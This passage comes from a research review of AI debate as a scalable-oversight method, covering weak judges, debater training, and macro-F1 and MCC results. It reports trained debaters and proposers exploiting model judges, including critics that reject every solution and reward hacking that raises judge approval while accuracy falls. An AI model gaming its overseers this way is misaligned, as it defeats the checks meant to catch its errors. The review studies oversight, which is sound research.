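In *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024), Charlie George and colleagues took up the idea of training the judge. They fine-tuned weak judges on 500 debates about questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and compared them with "blind" judges fine-tuned on the same questions without debates. On 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 scored 69.2% blind and 75.2% with best-of-4 debates between copies of GPT-4o. GPT-4o mini rose from 73.0% to 79.75%, about level with a blind GPT-4o at 79.8%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 never beat the blind judge, which fits Kenton and colleagues' suspicion. But GPT-4o mini also reached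 77.65% when it judged debates between copies of itself, so most of its gain did not require stronger debaters. That part of the gain may have come from the debaters' private reasoning before each reply. George and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings. A reader suggested that the judge might do best on debates like those in its training data. George answered that an untrained judge ranked the debaters in much the same order.

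In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported no meaningful gain from debate over consultancy on code and logic tasks, using GPT-5-mini debaters with a GPT-5-nano judge and a similar pair of small Qwen models. In May, the most detailed recent test, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), used larger models and found gains in three of five pairings. In its debates, one model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy, the critic, decides whether to agree, and a weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The matching consultancy has no critic, but the proposer still argues for its own answer, so no model is assigned a false answer to defend. The judge sees the whole problem in both debate and consultancy.

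They scored judges by macro-F1, because a judge that approves everything looks good when most solutions are correct. For each class of solution, correct and incorrect, F1 combines precision P (how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict) with recall R (how many solutions of that class it identifies):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. In June, the three researchers added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), which brought the total to eight combinations of task and models:

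| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
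| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Elasky and colleagues count five gains over consultancy. The gain for the gpt-oss judge on mathematics is less impressive because, as the last column shows, the judge did as well with the bare solution as with a debate. Debate only avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence. The code result for the larger Qwen pair also depends partly on the prompt. With a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 7.

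In the May paper, Elasky and colleagues argue that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the three successful pairings, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed after full debates. For the gpt-oss judge on code, the rate was 82% after consultancies and 31% after debates. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the data cannot separate the effects of the two conditions from each other or from the effect of general ability.

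The June figures cast some doubt on whether judges were checking the critic's claims. The larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which accounts for some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues concluded that judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic. The condition about the critic's ability has stronger support. Rebuttals again added nothing, since judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did as well as those who read the full exchange.

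A researcher who had worked on adversarial debate objected that letting the critic agree makes the protocol a grading aid, and that macro-F1 can favour whichever protocol yields more evenly split verdicts. Elasky and colleagues accepted the first point. In response to the second, they reported plain accuracy, which was higher than under consultancy by about 11 points on logic, 8 on code for the larger Qwen pair, and 2.5 and 5 for the two successful mathematics pairings. Those gains are real, but they come from a protocol that doesn't require any participant to argue for something false.

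*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed-side debate with a procedure in which two strong models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. Weak judges scored 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with the other procedure. On every question, exactly one of the two models started with the right answer, so choosing between their initial answers at random would have scored 50% on average.

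## Does rewarding persuasion make judges more accurate?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, and their theoretical result assumes that debaters play optimally. When OpenAI announced the idea in 2018, it hoped that "properly trained" agents would behave well. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo ratings, but their main debaters were ordinary chat models that they had not trained to win. A developer using debate as Irving and colleagues intended would reward debaters for winning throughout a long training run, and judge accuracy might then stop rising with Elo ratings.

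### The dispute over best-of-N

In the online discussion of February 2024, one reader was surprised that "more persuasive" did not mean training the debater against the judge, by adjusting its weights to raise the judge's approval. The reader thought the result generalised much less far without such training. The authors replied that best-of-N, with the judge as the scoring model, reasonably approximates moderate amounts of reinforcement learning. They agreed that real training would apply much more pressure and produce a wider spread of Elo ratings.

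The approximation breaks down for behaviour that the model rarely shows to begin with. Suppose a misleading tactic appears in one draft out of a thousand. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is:

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Best-of-16 would therefore almost never use the tactic, however well it worked on the judge. Training could make it routine, because each win with it makes the debater more likely to use it again. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, describe this as a general limit of selection methods. The limit applies to honest tactics too, so it does not show which side would gain more from training.

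Khan and colleagues report some limits to their findings. GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness stopped rising beyond 16 drafts, although they had also made the model's sampling more random for the 32-draft version, which may have hurt it. When they selected arguments with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without chat training, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell and its link with debater skill weakened. They note that their original trend also held for judges that played no part in selecting arguments. This is a fair answer, and GPT-4-Base may have been a poor scorer, since it strongly favoured answers in one position. Still, a developer who trained debaters against a model judge and then relied on human judges would face a similar mismatch between the model used to shape the arguments and the people judging them.

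The strongest predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used. Much of the trend therefore reflects differences between GPT-4-Turbo and weaker models, and a more capable model may both win more debates and find better quotes. Rewarding a single model for winning would not necessarily make judges more accurate. Selection did raise both persuasiveness and judge accuracy for individual models, but Arnesen and colleagues consider it unclear whether accuracy rises or falls with persuasiveness among debaters at GPT-4's level.

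In the same discussion, the authors considered what would happen if people debated before a judge they knew to be a model. They expected the debaters to use strange adversarial strategies, and would not have been surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. They would not have counted this heavily against debate, because current models are much more vulnerable to such strategies than people are. But conceding that the link might break is serious for training, where a model judge usually has to supply the reward.

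### Training debaters on assigned sides

Ansh Radhakrishnan, one of the ten authors of the 2024 study, had already tried training at Anthropic. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used two-choice QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge, and started all models from versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The reward for the debater defending answer A was:

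reward = judge's score for A − judge's score for B

The other debater received the same number with the opposite sign. Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and applying best-of-N selection to the trained debaters raised them further. A rough reading of about 30 debates also suggested that the arguments had improved.

Rewarding persuasion did not clearly make the judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against the debaters' ratings and found no strong effect. Accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but the judge was also learning from the correct answers during those steps, and the figures pool debaters of every strength. A judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were too weak for better debating to help, and did not regard the result as significant evidence against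 debate.

Arnesen and colleagues got a clearer result the following year, again using QuALITY and hiding the story from the judge. They first fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a judge, using human verdicts from the New York University study and from Khan and colleagues. This made its stated confidence more reliable and reduced its tendency to agree with consultants. Their debater was Llama-3-8B, a much smaller open model, in a version that could read a whole story. They trained it first to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, and then through debates against itself.

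In each practice debate, one side wrote two alternative speeches on each of its two turns, which gave four possible endings. The judge read all four. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side across the endings that followed from it, so a first speech's score depended on the second speeches that came after it. None of this practice used the correct answers.

The next step was a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs by making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The usual version records only which output won. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If c₁ and c₂ are the judge's average confidence after two alternative speeches, the model should learn to prefer the first with this probability:

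target = σ(7 × (c₁ − c₂))

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. If two speeches lead to 70% and 50% confidence, the target is about 80%. If they lead to 51% and 50%, the target is about 52%, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Each of two training iterations added 7,512 pairs, drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions.

Before this preference training, the debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself. The fully trained version won 67%, and judge accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with it (p < 10⁻⁶). Training also raised the consultant's share of the judge's votes from 36% to about half, but the judge became no more accurate with it. The 4-point gain is only about 17 of the 433 test questions. That is too few to give such a small p-value from one verdict per question before and after training, so the calculation must use more data, perhaps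 from the intermediate versions. The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small and comes from one dataset and one judge.

### How much did rebuttal contribute?

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy to find the source of debate's advantage. All three used the same consultants, which they had trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

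| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, with no replies | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% |

Averaging helps because it cancels a judge's tendency to agree with whichever case it hears. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in A after hearing the case for A, and 60% confident in B after hearing the case for B. Taken alone, the second verdict favours B. But 60% for B means 40% for A, so the average is 60% for A, the answer with the stronger case.

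Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, and seven of those points remained when neither side could answer the other. Rebuttal may not explain the other two either, because judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, which contain no replies. Showing the judge a case for each answer accounted for most of the gain and rebuttal added little, as the 2024 Google DeepMind result on extra rounds had suggested.

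An opponent may matter more during training. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before preference training. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the drop was barely significant, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech was repeated from its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned, judge the same models. The debaters' win rates under GPT-4o and under the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Apparently, the debater had learned to make arguments that work on judges in general, while the consultant had partly learned what worked on one judge.

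The UCL DARK researchers did not train any model to win at double consultancy, the closest alternative to debate. Such training would amount to debate training without replies, much like Radhakrishnan's experiment, where accuracy did not clearly rise. The two studies used different models and judges, so it's hard to tell whether replies explain their different results.

A debater trained on assigned sides has practised defending wrong answers as often as right ones, but it could still help to train another model if its debates produced better labels. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debated each question, and four smaller models learned to answer with the transcripts in view. The researchers then trained the larger model on the smaller models' averaged answers. Across four datasets,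 this raised the larger model's accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points over the same procedure without debate. The debaters were not rewarded for winning, so the gain is only weak evidence about the effect of rewarding persuasion.

### Training models to defend their own answers

Two groups took a more direct approach in 2026 by training a model to solve problems through debate. They used the same roles as Elasky and colleagues (a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge), but rewarded the critic when the judge rejected the solution. They also mainly measured the accuracy of the proposer's solutions rather than that of the judge's verdicts, because a developer would use the solutions after training.

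Wells and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer improved more with a critic than without one, though less than when training rewarded it for matching the true answers. But in the longer form of debate, the judge became much less reliable after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to argue against every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

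The solutions could keep improving because training rewarded each of eight attempts at a problem relative to their average. If a judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than incorrect ones. Rewarding persuasion can make a judge less accurate while the model it trains gets better. Wells and colleagues call their results preliminary. The published comparison used one random seed, and they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

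A larger study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues), followed in August 2026. It used a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both proposer and critic. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

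The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge voted eight times on whether the proposer's final answer was correct. If six votes went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training the proposer on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the true answers. They used the true answers only to measure progress in the other two conditions. These are the peak accuracies on problems held out from training:

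| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The statistical comparison strongly favours debate over the version without a critic, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates the certainty of this result because it counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The figure for true answers comes from a single training run.

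After the peak, the proposer's accuracy fell without a critic, even as the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters more in practice than the two-point difference, because a developer with no answer key could not see the decline and stop in time.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

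TP and TN count the correct solutions that the judge accepts and the incorrect ones that it rejects. FP counts the incorrect solutions it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one. This result is weaker than the upward trend Khan and colleagues reported on QuALITY, because the judge mostly kept its accuracy without gaining any. But it comes from actual training, on a task with no hidden text.

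Showing the judge two solutions side by side did not give the same protection. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose the better of two attempts, with no critic, the proposer exploited it even faster than in the ordinary version. This limits what can be concluded from the success of double consultancy. In QuALITY, the judge always sees a case for the correct answer, whereas two attempts at a mathematics problem can both be wrong and both be written to please the judge.

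Letting the proposer rebut the critic brought no advantage with the normal judge, but it helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The judge's accuracy then fell least with a rebuttal, more with a critic alone and most with neither. The proposer's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. A judge that can check most of a solution unaided needs the rebuttal less, which may be why earlier experiments found so little benefit.

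It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes an experiment on code, formal proofs and visual puzzles. For each problem, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, then varied how strongly they selected among the solutions and among the critiques. Each solution faced actual critiques instead of the stock reply that Khan and colleagues had used. On code and proofs, adding a critic reduced the damage from selecting solutions that pleased the judge, but selecting the critiques as well made almost no difference. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, using a fixed critic worked no better than using none, and they concluded that the two sides must train together. The results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty solutions may not push a proposer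 far enough to defeat a fixed critic, while thousands of training updates might. Arcadia Alignment treats success with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and Kenton and colleagues do not know why it stayed below the level reached with true answers. In a side experiment that may help explain the gap, a critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could evidently learn to recognise errors, but the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for the critic to learn how to explain them.

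Kenton and colleagues also warn that unrestricted debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge. In their early runs without restrictions, the critic soon won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.
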